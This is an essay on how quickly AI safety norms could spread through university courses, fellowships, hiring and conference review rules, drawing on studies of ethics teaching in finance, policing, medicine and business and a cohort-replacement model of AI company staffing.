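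Tan and colleagues taught their own course in 2024 as a seven-week graduate elective at a Japanese science and engineering university, with one three-and-a-half-hour class each week. The 35 students worked in groups and did no programming. For the midterm, each group chose a real type of failure, such as a model inventing facts, and sketched how to test for it and reduce it. For the final project, they wrote a research plan that had to set out the risks, who might suffer harm, how to test for it, and what would count as success.

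Nineteen students answered a voluntary survey after the course. Sixteen said they had at least somewhat achieved its goal for reasoning about ethics and safety, and two said they hadn't achieved it at all. One student project later became a workshop paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The results are encouraging for a first attempt, but barely half the class replied, and those who did were judging their own progress.

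All of these courses teach skills that a careful researcher needs. The Japanese course probably comes closest to also teaching a norm, because each group had to present its risk analysis and answer questions from other students. That gave students some practice in expecting one from each other, though the survey had no question about whether they came to see it as an obligation.

### From decision to classroom

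These are rough estimates of the time between deciding to teach something and teaching it to the first students:

| Route | Years |
|---|---|
| Required part of a degree, through the next ACM guidelines | 8–11 |
| Required part of a degree, at one university | 1.5–4 |
| Elective, by one willing instructor | 0.25–1 |
| Student-run reading group | 0.1–0.4 |

At a single university, approval takes one and a half to two years, and it can take up to about two more years for students to reach the relevant course. Teaching the norm in the first year would avoid the second delay. Going through national guidelines adds a wait of about seven years for the next edition. It's hard to see why anyone who takes short timelines seriously would choose that route, except as a hedge in case timelines turn out to be longer.

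An instructor who wants to add a class on failure reporting to an existing elective can usually do so the next time the course runs. A new elective may take longer if a committee has to approve it. These timelines apply only if the instructor is already interested. Biasi and Ma's results suggest that many aren't, and persuading them or waiting for their successors could take years.

Student groups can change what they teach even faster. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group run by students at MIT, who replaced the spring curriculum with a new one for summer 2026. The readings cover forecasts of AI progress, models that pretend to share their developers' goals, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI, and policy. Nobody has to approve the changes, so the organisers can add a new paper within weeks.

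However, a reading group reaches only the students who choose to come. That's a bigger drawback for norms than for knowledge, because members know that a few other enthusiasts learned the same standard but can't assume that everyone in their year did, as they could after a compulsory course.

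## Do norms taught to students survive into their working lives?

Some norms that people learn as students or trainees still affect how they behave years later. The best evidence comes from finance, policing and business. In computing, researchers have mostly asked students about their attitudes soon after a course, and have rarely checked how those students later behaved at work.

Selection makes this kind of research difficult. People who take an ethics course or train at a famous hospital may have differed from everyone else before they started:

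observed difference = effect of the training + difference that would have existed anyway

Random assignment removes the second term on average. Universities rarely assign courses at random, so researchers look for events that have a similar effect, such as a rule change that gives one year's candidates a different exam.

### Ethics teaching in computing

The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises three studies by Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto on short ethics modules in ordinary computer science courses. In the first, from 2022, two modules significantly increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in raising ethical issues. The second, from 2023, looked at students who had modules in several courses, and concluded that a modest number spread over a degree may be enough. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla,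 Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores in that second study fell between semesters and recovered when students took another module. If attitudes start to fade within months, that's a bad sign for graduates, who get no more modules unless an employer provides them.

The third study, from 2024, asked students about their work placements in industry or research. Their answers suggested that the modules had helped them to recognise and deal with ethical problems there. This is much more direct evidence about conduct at work, but the students were judging themselves. Harvard's evaluation of a similar programme, in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), relied on even softer measures, such as whether students found the sessions interesting, which more than 80% did in every course.

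Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed 464 computing students and professionals. Those who had taken a course on ethics or professionalism scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and of confidence to act. They also believed more strongly that technology alone can solve all problems, which most ethics teachers do not intend. The study adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and whether people were still students, but not for why some had taken a course, so the courses may not have caused either difference. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), which introduced the questionnaire they used, noted a lack of comparable data on whether classroom discussion carries over into professional decisions.

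Computing has one randomised experiment on ethical decisions, though it tested a document rather than a course. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios. In one, a developer could copy company data onto a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. About half the participants first read the ACM's code of ethics, while the rest learned only that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards. Reading the code made no significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals.

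This experiment is limited evidence against ethics teaching, because reading a code takes only minutes and each group had about fifty professionals. With groups that small, it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in any one scenario.

McNamara and colleagues also found a more interesting side result in a scenario that resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, but a memorable case may well influence students more than a list of principles.

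By their counts, 42 of the 105 professionals (40%) agreed to write the software, compared with 19% of the students. Most of the professionals were over 40 and came from a paid panel, so the two groups aren't really comparable. Still, the gap is consistent with working life weakening the norms people learned as students.

Abdalla and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct. They asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States which companies they had applied to, and then whether they objected to things like military work or exploitative working conditions. They asked respondents whose applications seemed to conflict with their objections to explain. All the respondents' universities taught some AI ethics, but most respondents put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical issues, and they often defended applying to companies whose activities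 they objected to. One said they "will take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Because the study had no comparison group of students without ethics teaching, nobody can tell whether the teaching made these students care more than they otherwise would have.

### Classroom lessons that changed behaviour

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reviewed the few studies of whether university ethics classes change what students do. He found no sign of an overall effect, but thought the research was too limited to support a conclusion.

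He later helped run a much better test. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then checked what food the students bought. In the group that studied meat, meat's share of meal-plan spending fell from 52% to 45%, according to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, and didn't recover in the two months of data. A follow-up with 730 students, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, also found a decrease.

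A drop of that size could mean that one meat-eater in seven gave up meat, or that everyone cut back slightly. The drop is large for one lesson, but students could easily order something else, and nobody's grade or salary depended on ordering meat.

Finance provides a harder test because misconduct there can be profitable. In 2010, the qualifying exam for American investment advisers cut the weight of questions on rules and ethics from 80% to 50% and raised the weight of technical material by the same amount. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year but had passed different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

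Selection is a much smaller problem here than in the computing surveys, since the version of the exam depended on when people took it, though people who entered finance before 2010 may still have differed from those who entered later. According to MIT Sloan's press release on the same research, *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), the analysis covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives from 2007 to 2017, and compared people with similar experience and qualifications. The same pattern held for fraud, theft and deception. Everyone in finance presumably knows that theft is against the rules, so the older exam seems to have changed what advisers thought acceptable, as well as what they knew.

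This is probably the most encouraging result for spreading norms through teaching. Studying for an exam is a modest intervention, and the data continue for seven years after the change. However, the main figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the effect weakened over time. Candidates also needed to pass the exam for their work, which gave them a stronger reason to take ethics seriously than most computing students have.

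### Learning on the job

Professional training often continues in a workplace, where newcomers can see what experienced people really do. American obstetricians, for example, train in a hospital for four years after medical school. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) examines 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York by 4,124 obstetricians from 107 training programmes, and ranks the programmes by how often their graduates' patients had major complications. The rate was 10.3% for graduates of the best fifth of programmes and 13.6% for the worst fifth, after adjusting for differences between patients and the doctors' years of experience.

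The best programmes may simply attract the best young doctors. To test this, the researchers added scores from licensing exams, which doctors typically take near the start of their hospital training, and the rankings hardly changed. They had complete scores for 74% of the doctors. Asch admits that either the training matters more than what doctors bring to it or the exams don't measure clinical ability. The second explanation is quite plausible, since a licensing exam seems a poor way to predict who will be good at caesareans. Graduates of the best programmes may also get jobs alongside better colleagues. Even if training explained the whole difference, that wouldn't show that norms last, because avoiding a haemorrhage is largely a matter of skill.

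*The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force* (Adger, Ross and Sloan, 2023), a study of the Dallas police, deals with both problems better. After at least 36 weeks at the academy, recruits spend six months on patrol with experienced officers, called field training officers. Recruits can't choose their trainers, and the department assigns trainers without regard to how recruits did at the academy. The paper treats these assignments as nearly random within each of the city's seven police divisions.

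The study measured how often each trainer had used force before meeting the recruit, adjusting for the kinds of calls the trainer answered. Trainers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 138%. Recruits whose first trainer was one standard deviation more forceful went on to use force 12% more often, and the effect lasted at least two and a half years. The published version of the study found an increase of 14–18%, according to Northeastern University's *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers*. Almost all of the increase came from the first trainer, and it persisted through the end of the data.

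Recruits spend only about ten weeks with that first trainer, seven at the start and three at the end, with two other trainers in between. Adger and colleagues also found that recruits with more forceful trainers didn't make more felony arrests or spend longer on calls. They seem to have picked up a lower threshold for using force, which is much closer to a norm than to a skill, though it's one most police reformers would like to get rid of.

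### What managers learn at business school

A business degree involves far more teaching than an ethics module, and its graduates may not run a company until decades later. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) examines what happens when a chief executive with a business degree replaces one without. Within five years, wages fall by 6% in listed American companies and 3% in Danish ones, compared with companies that appoint someone without a business degree. Output, investment and employment don't grow any faster.

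When foreign demand raised a Danish company's value added per worker by 10%, managers without business degrees raised wages by 1.7%, while managers with business degrees didn't raise them at all. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to ideas that business schools spread, above all that managers should put shareholders first.

Selection could bias these results in two ways. First, a struggling company might choose a business graduate because it already plans to cut costs. The researchers therefore looked at appointments that followed a retirement or death, and found similar effects. In the United States, they also used the share of MBA holders on company boards, since boards with more of them are much more likely to appoint a business graduate. Such boards might hold down wages whoever runs the company, but the researchers found no difference in trends between these companies and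 others before the old chief executive retired.

Second, people who choose business school may already be less inclined to share profits. This objection matters more for education and is harder to rule out. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) tried to address it using role models' influence on what Danish students choose to study. If a role model makes students more likely to take a business degree but doesn't otherwise affect how they later treat workers, this separates the effect of the degree from the kind of person who chooses it. The results again pointed to the education. But a role model could also influence students' attitudes toward workers, and the 2025 version leaves the issue to a companion paper. There is strong evidence that managers with business degrees pay less, but weaker evidence that the degrees are the reason.

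### Short lessons or long immersion?

It would be tempting to conclude that short lessons fade and long immersion lasts. The studies that measured behaviour don't fit that pattern very well:

| Training | Amount | Outcome | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class on the ethics of meat | One article and a 50-minute discussion | Food purchases | 2 months |
| Investment advisers' exam | Study for one exam | Misconduct | Data to 7 years after the exam changed |
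| Police field training | About 10 weeks with the first trainer | Use of force | At least 2.5 years |
| Obstetric training | 4 years | Patients' complications | Years into practice |
| Business degree | A degree or executive programme | Employees' wages | After becoming chief executive |

Policing offers the best direct comparison of classrooms and workplaces. Adger and colleagues report that earlier studies of classroom training for police found little or no long-term effect on how officers enforce the law. But *A Cognitive View of Policing* describes a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago officers in which training taught them to consider more explanations for a person's behaviour. Trained officers used less force, made fewer discretionary arrests and were less likely to be injured. So training away from the job can affect conduct even where the job has a strong culture.

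The short lessons that worked seem to have dealt with decisions that people would soon face repeatedly, such as what to eat or how to read a suspect's behaviour. General computing ethics is much less specific. This is a guess from a handful of studies, but it would favour teaching AI students one concrete habit, such as listing every failed experiment before submitting a paper, over a broad survey of AI's possible harms.

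Most AI safety courses resemble the computing modules. They take a few hours a week, and any evaluation tends to rely on what students report at the end, as it did for the Japanese elective. These reports can't establish what graduates will do when a manager presses them to meet a deadline.

A mentored research project is much more like field training. The student watches an experienced researcher decide which odd results to investigate and which failures to report, and learns what colleagues will accept. If the Dallas findings apply here, a single summer could have a lasting effect. That would help greatly on short timelines, but it depends on having enough good mentors, and a trainer's influence over armed patrol work may not carry over to AI research.

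The same result should worry people who rely on courses, because every recruit in Dallas had been through the academy, yet recruits still differed according to whom they first worked with. A graduate who learned to report failures might join a team whose leader quietly omits them, and that leader would then act as the field trainer. Official policy may not help much. *Perceptions and Attitudes of Field Training Officers (FTOs)* (Rizer, 2025) studied three American police departments and found that the cultural messages trainers gave recruits often differed sharply from the departments' rules.

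### When an employer rewards the opposite

Ethics teaching had less effect on investment advisers whose workplaces conflicted with it. The older exam made less difference at firms where misconduct was common. It also made little or no difference to people who had already committed misconduct or had spent several years in the industry.

Some advisers left instead. Those who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave firms going through a scandal, and Kowaleski and colleagues found that such departures predicted further scandals. Leaving may be right for the individual, but it makes it harder to spread a norm inside the firm. In the earlier example of 100 senior posts, eight of the ten newcomers each year hold the norm. If eight of the ten leavers held it too, replacement wouldn't raise the share of senior staff who hold it.

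People who stay may change gradually. *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* (Weng, Van Parys and colleagues, 2020) followed 2,714 American specialists in adult medicine who qualified in 2002 and moved to a different region after their hospital training. About ten years later, they took another exam. On some questions, the right answer was the least aggressive treatment. After adjustment for their original scores, doctors in the regions with the most intensive care were at the 44th percentile on those questions, and those in the least intensive regions were at the 53rd.

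That change is smaller than the percentiles suggest: less than half a question on an exam with about sixteen questions of this type. Doctors who already preferred aggressive treatment may also have moved to places that practise it. On the other hand, the exam tested whether doctors could identify the conservative treatment, not whether they used it. Some may have kept the knowledge but stopped acting on it, and the exam would then miss most of the change in how they practised.

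Companies, by contrast, reward business graduates for what they learned. Profits rise after their appointment, by 1.6 percentage points of return on assets in the United States, and the share price does better too. They also earn more than comparable managers without business degrees. Even if business schools did cause the fall in wages, their success is little evidence about whether an AI safety norm can last when following it costs the employer money, as when a company delays a product launch to run another safety test.

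People can also hold a norm privately without changing what their company does. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections to the cheating software only with their managers, not with the authorities. Abdalla and colleagues point to research suggesting that computing students learn early on what employers value, and that if employers test only technical ability for the most desirable jobs and internships, students conclude that ethical judgement won't help them. An employer could change that by asking applicants about a time they reported a failed experiment and hiring those who answer well. If only the more careful companies do so, graduates who hold the norm will tend to work there, leaving the least careful companies to hire the people least affected by the teaching.

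## How long before graduates decide how AI systems are built?

A master's student who takes a new course would probably need at least five years to gain a real say in how a frontier AI company builds its models, and could easily need more than ten. A PhD student would usually need longer. Changing how the company normally works would take several more years, because enough of these graduates would first have to reach senior posts.

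Good statistics exist on how long degrees take, and reasonable ones on how fast AI companies grow, but estimates of how long graduates take to get from a first job to real authority are mostly guesswork.

### From a degree to a first job

People who received a computer science PhD from an American university in 2024 had started the programme a median of 5.7 years earlier and finished their bachelor's degree a median of eight years earlier, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. Their median age was 30.4. Someone who started a PhD this autumn and took the median time would finish in the middle of 2032. An undergraduate who took a safety course two years before graduating and then followed the typical path to a PhD would start work about ten years after the course.

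Doctorates are shorter in much of Europe, and students can take a course partway through one. A fifth-year PhD student who picks up a norm this winter could be working at an AI company by the end of 2027. If timelines are short, it makes much more sense to teach students who are about to finish than new ones.

Graduates then have to find a job, which has become harder. In late 2025, only 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies had a year's experience or less, compared with 15% in both 2019 and 2023. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert it surveyed expected the share to stay close to its current low, at 7.8% in 2040, while superforecasters expected 10%.

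The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) found a similar fall when it analysed hiring at twelve large technology companies. Entry-level hiring had fallen by about 65% since 2019, and overall hiring by 25%. These figures imply that the junior share of hiring fell by a little over half, the same proportion as a drop from 15% to 7%.

SignalFire's explanation is that AI now does the routine coding and testing that graduates used to learn from. Senior engineers spend more time reviewing code, so a junior who produces a lot of it can slow a team down. The 2025 graduates of the top 20 American computer science programmes were 45% less likely than 2022 graduates to get a job at one of the large companies, and twice as likely to call themselves founders. Founders have authority from the first day, but very few new startups train frontier models.

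None of this is specific to frontier AI companies, which may hire more people straight from PhDs than Apple or Netflix does. But if they hire like the rest of the industry, many graduates will spend their first few years working somewhere other than a frontier AI company.

### How quickly newcomers fill a company

Once graduates start arriving, a simple model of cohort replacement gives a rough idea of how fast they could change the make-up of a company. Suppose that nobody on the staff holds a certain norm today. Each year the headcount grows by a fraction g, and a fraction d of the staff leave. A share c of the people who join hold the norm. (The letters c and d had other meanings in the earlier formula, which was for a group of constant size.)

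If the company starts with N people, N × (1 − d)^t of them are still there after t years, and the company as a whole has grown to N × (1 + g)^t. The original staff therefore make up ((1 − d)/(1 + g))^t of the total. Everyone else has joined since, and a share c of them hold the norm:

share holding the norm after t years = c × [1 − ((1 − d)/(1 + g))^t]

A norm spreads much faster when the field is growing quickly. In the most favourable case, where every newcomer holds the norm (c = 1), half the staff hold it after 6.9 years if growth (g) and the exit rate (d) are both 5%. If growth is 30% and the exit rate is 10%, it takes 1.9 years.

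However, the share cannot exceed c. If only 30% of newcomers hold the norm, it will never reach half the staff by this route, and reaching a quarter takes 4.9 years even in the faster field.

All those rates are invented, but real figures can replace them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Since 2022, research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic.

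According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If people left at a steady rate, the annual exit rate was about 11% at Anthropic (1 − √0.80), 12% at Google DeepMind and 18% at OpenAI.

| Company | Growth per year | Exits per year | Years until half the staff are newcomers | Years until 25% hold the norm, if 30% of newcomers do |
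|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12% | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 18% | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 152% | 11% | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The exit rates in the table look about right, since they are reasonably close to rough estimates from Zeki's data. Zeki counted 22 arrivals for every departure at Anthropic and 5.7 at OpenAI. Growth is arrivals minus departures, so the exit rate should be growth divided by one less than this ratio. That gives 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's ratio has fallen from about 12 in 2023 to 2 in 2026, so it probably now has a higher exit rate than the table shows, slower growth, or both.

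The growth rates are a bigger problem, because they can't last. Four more years at 152% would make Anthropic's research and engineering staff forty times as large. Companies may also stop hiring researchers long before then if AI takes over more of the research. The table is therefore more a description of the last few years than a forecast.

Many of the newcomers have already worked in the field. Nolan reports that of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. When someone moves between these companies, both companies' figures show turnover, but the industry keeps the same people with the same norms.

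Zeki found that research and engineering hiring grew by 23% a year. If staff numbers across the industry grow at the same rate, and we assume that 5% of people leave the field each year, half the people in the industry would be newcomers after 2.7 years. That's still fast, but much slower than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Who the newcomers are

These numbers seem at first to favor changing norms through education. If half of a company's technical staff can turn over in a year or two, careful graduates could soon become the majority.

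Rapidly growing companies mostly hire people who finished studying years ago. Suppose a frontier company's hiring looks like that of the top technology companies, with 7% of hires in their first year of work. A course that starts now could have reached only that 7%, so c starts at no more than 0.07, even if every student in the country takes the course and accepts the norm. With growth of 30% and an exit rate of 10%, only about 5% of staff would hold the norm three years after the first graduates arrived. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because some graduates would arrive as experienced hires after a year or two elsewhere. But c would rise slowly, as graduates of the course became a larger part of the experienced workforce.

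Rapid growth can also destroy a norm. If everyone at a company investigates odd results before scaling up a model, and the company then hires many people who don't, the same formula gives how long it takes for the careful staff to become a minority. At Anthropic's recent rates of growth and turnover, that would be about eight months. Companies can avoid this by choosing recruits carefully and training them well. But teaching a company's norms to experienced recruits is a form of conversion, which doesn't require universities.

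The calculation also assumes that people who hold the norm are no more likely to leave than anyone else. The investment advisers who had studied more ethics were more likely to quit firms in trouble, and AI researchers who hold the norm may do the same. Suppose 30% of newcomers hold the norm and the company grows by 30% a year. If people who hold the norm leave at 20% a year and everyone else at 10%, the share who hold it levels off at about 26% instead of 30%. The difference is smaller than I would have guessed, mainly because the growing company keeps hiring more people who hold the norm.

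### Headcount and authority

A more serious weakness is that the model counts people equally, but most people at an AI company have little say in which system to train next or how long to test it.

Anthropic is an extreme example of how little headcount can reflect formal power. The Information reported that the company once grew from 85 employees to 300 within a year. It had about 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even if all 85 of the earlier employees had stayed, they would make up less than 2% of the staff.

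According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters once Anthropic's shares start trading. Other employees will receive a special class of shares that can vote on only a few matters. The co-founders won't have complete control, because an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. But hiring more engineers won't by itself change who the co-founders or trustees are.

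The people who lead the technical work, rather than shareholders, decide how to run an experiment. The Chinese company DeepSeek provides some evidence about how experienced these people are. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Johnston and Zegart studied the people behind DeepSeek's first five papers and disputed the company's reputation for relying on young and inexperienced researchers. A core group of 31 had contributed to all five papers, and they averaged more than 1,500 citations each for their earlier and current work.

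That average is misleading because a few famous researchers can raise it a lot. The median for the core group was roughly 700, according to the Hoover Institution's June 2026 update. It has since risen to 1,200, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's recent papers heavily. Citations are also a poor measure of age or experience, since a 27-year-old who co-wrote one celebrated paper can have thousands. The evidence therefore suggests that DeepSeek's leading researchers are not unknowns, but it doesn't show that they are old.

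In the update, DeepSeek's pool of authors grew from 223 to 356, while the number who had worked on every paper, now seven in total, stayed at 31. Newcomers could not have joined this group, because nobody who arrived in 2026 can have worked on a paper from 2024. But the steady number suggests that the original core stayed and kept contributing as the company grew.

Several leaders sometimes leave an AI lab at once. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Google DeepMind lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had spent 27 years at Google, and three other prominent researchers. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, gave up day-to-day control the same month, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, already the chief technology officer, took over. Top jobs usually go to people who are already near the top, so even heavy turnover among leaders does little for recent graduates.

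Management posts are also growing more slowly than technical staff. SignalFire found that engineering managers at large technology companies now supervise about twelve engineers each, up from about ten. But it also describes a growing class of senior engineers who manage nobody yet have the scope that managers and directors used to have. This could help a talented graduate gain authority sooner, without waiting for a management job to open.

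Counting senior posts instead of all staff would account for some of this in the model. Suppose the number of senior posts grows by 5% a year, 15% of their holders leave each year, and 30% of new appointees hold the norm. All three figures are assumptions. People who hold the norm would then fill a quarter of senior posts 8.5 years after the first of them are appointed, compared with 4.9 years in the example with 30% growth.

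But a share smaller than a quarter may be enough. If the one person who signs off a safety test insists on full reporting of failures, everyone whose model goes through that test has to comply. A committed minority can also sometimes sway a larger group. So the date when the first graduates gain authority is a sensible lower limit, and the date when graduates hold a substantial share of senior posts is a more cautious estimate.

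### Adding up the years

A new course must first be approved, which takes anywhere from a few months to two years, though some universities have sped up their procedures. Virginia Commonwealth University used to take a year and a half to design and approve a course, and now takes months or sometimes weeks, according to *The computer science major is dying* (Hollingsworth, 2026).

The promotion times below are the least certain part of the total. I assume that someone with a master's degree needs three to eight years of work to become a senior practitioner, and that someone with a PhD needs two to five, since a PhD already includes several years of research.

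| Stage | Master's route, years | PhD route, years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the material | 0.25–2 | 0.25–2 | Universities' timetables |
| Studying | 1–2 | 5.7 | Assumption for master's; American median for PhD |
| Finding a job | 0.25–0.5 | 0.25–0.5 | Assumption |
| Gaining authority | 3–8 | 2–5 | Assumption |
| Changing how the company builds systems | 0.25–1 | 0.25–1 | Assumption |
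| **Total for the first graduates** | **about 5–13.5** | **about 8.5–14** | Sum |
| **Total until a quarter of senior posts** | **about 10–22** | **about 13–23** | Sum plus 4.9–8.5 years from the model |

The first graduates of the fastest master's route would be able to change how AI systems are built in the second half of 2031. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 is right, they would be about four years too late. If Ord's median date of 2038 is right, the first graduates from both routes could be in time, but only the fastest master's route would have put graduates in a quarter of senior posts by then.

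Promotion could be faster than this at a company that is growing rapidly. If staff numbers grow by 100% a year and 15% of staff leave each year, someone who has stayed for two years has been there longer than about 80% of the staff. If both rates are 5%, the figure is under 20%. But long service doesn't guarantee seniority, particularly at companies that can afford to hire famous researchers from rivals.

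The quickest way to shorten the total is to start with people who have already done most of their studying. For a student in the last year of a PhD, the 5.7 years of study shrink to one or less, and the lower end of the total falls from 8.5 years to under four. People who already have the technical skills can skip the degree.

### Short research fellowships

AI safety fellowships take people who can already program or do research, give them a few weeks or months of training or mentored work, and help them move into jobs in AI safety.

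MATS, one of the largest AI safety fellowships, now runs three times a year. Its autumn 2026 fellowship in Berkeley and London lasted ten weeks and ended in December, less than six months after the June application deadline. ARENA, a London course in technical skills for AI safety, lasts five weeks. Applications for its latest round closed on 8 March 2026, and the course ended on 26 June. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and people who applied by October could start in January.

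The reported placement rates are impressive:

- MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active.
- Anthropic reports that more than 35% of its past fellows went on to work there full-time on AI safety. It has had over 200 fellows since early 2025, so this probably means around 70 people.
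- ARENA reports that six of the 26 people who finished its latest course had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months. Another six were going through a hiring process.

But it's hard to know how many of these people would have got there anyway. All six ARENA participants with jobs had their offers before the course began, and eight of the 26 were already doing AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived. Only two of the hiring processes resulted from participants' time there. ARENA published these figures soon after the course, so some of the others may well have found jobs since.

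MATS has a similar problem with selection. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and it made roughly 120 offers. People who can get one of those offers would have good prospects without MATS. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what they had gained, the most common answers were better research or technical skills, a stronger CV and professional contacts. The 123 people who replied were probably among the more successful and enthusiastic alumni, as MATS points out.

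Fellowships may still spread norms better than courses, since a MATS fellow works with an experienced researcher, much as the Dallas police recruits did with their trainers. But when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it found that a shortage of senior people to supervise others was a major limit on growth. Technical organisations responded by hiring mostly people who needed little supervision.

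That shortage may get worse. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026, but just over 1,000 people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2025. MATS has about 100 mentors for every 120 fellows. At that ratio, 2,000 fellows would need nearly 1,700 mentor places a year. Some mentors can take fellows several times a year, and other programmes assign more fellows to each mentor, but it seems unlikely that all 2,000 could get close attention from someone with long experience.

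The larger difficulty is that fellows tend to get research jobs. MATS found in interviews that frontier AI companies separate safety research from the work of building safety measures into their products. Building those measures requires experienced software engineers who know the company's systems, and companies mostly fill those jobs from their existing staff. Fellows may do excellent research, but a researcher who discovers a problem has to persuade somebody else to change the product.

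A few alumni do work on model development. In 2024, MATS listed three early alumni who said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them were involved in pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a company trains a model on huge amounts of data. Many people in AI safety would count this as a failure, because it uses safety funding to train people who then make AI more powerful. But it could help spread norms, since these people work directly on how the company builds its models. That depends on whether they keep the norms they learned, which nobody has measured.

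Under the same assumptions as for PhD graduates, a fellow would need roughly three to seven years after applying to gain enough authority to change how a company builds its systems. An engineer with long experience leading projects might need two. Fellowships are therefore much faster than degrees, but still mostly too slow for the shortest timelines.

Experienced people have the best chance of influencing how AI systems are built in time, but they are the least likely to apply for fellowships. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships suit people at the start of their careers. Someone with an established career would have to leave a good job and take a large pay cut for about three months, with no guarantee of work afterwards. The essay proposes identifying people with strong records, inviting them to a weekend workshop, and then offering grants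 to those who want to change careers. One commenter objects that the sacrifices help select committed people. That concern is reasonable when hiring for a small safety organisation, but much less so when trying to change norms at a frontier AI company, where the most useful recruit may be a senior engineer who stays in their job.

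## Do conference review rules change research practice faster?

Conference rules can change the contents of thousands of AI papers within a year, and they apply to senior researchers as well as students. The evidence that they change the research itself is much weaker, and there is very little evidence on whether they affect how companies train their models.

### How a review rule works

Machine learning researchers mostly publish at annual conferences instead of in journals. The leading general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each conference's program chairs, the researchers in charge of choosing that year's papers, write most of the rules for authors and reviewers.

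A rule can go from idea to practice in months. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes how NeurIPS introduced a checklist on experimental methods. Researchers proposed it in late 2018, NeurIPS tried it on its final 2018 papers in January 2019, and by May every author had to fill it in.

Under NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist Guidelines*, a paper without the checklist faces desk rejection, meaning the organisers turn it down without a full review. The answers matter less, because NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) says that answering "no" usually isn't a reason to reject a paper and that reviewers should generally reward authors for being open about limitations. This is sensible, since penalising honest answers would encourage people to hide problems, but it also means that an author can complete the form without changing anything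 else.

Reviewers can also flag a paper for possible ethical problems. Specialist ethics reviewers then comment on it and suggest remedies. They can't reject it, though the program chairs can in extreme cases.

Persuading conference chairs to adopt a rule may take longer than applying it. Hecht and colleagues first circulated their proposal for reviewing broader impacts in 2018, and NeurIPS adopted a version of it in 2020. If the chairs adopted a new rule this winter, it could apply to papers submitted in about May 2027 and published late that year. That is probably too late for the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027, but far sooner than a new course, which takes five years or more. A rule can disappear just as fast, because each year's chairs can drop their predecessors' rules.

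### The code policy of 2019

The checklist was one of three measures that NeurIPS introduced to make results easier to reproduce. The second was a challenge in which volunteers, many of them students on university courses, tried to repeat the experiments in accepted papers. The third was a code policy, under which NeurIPS expected but didn't require researchers to release their code if their accepted paper reported experiments with a new algorithm.

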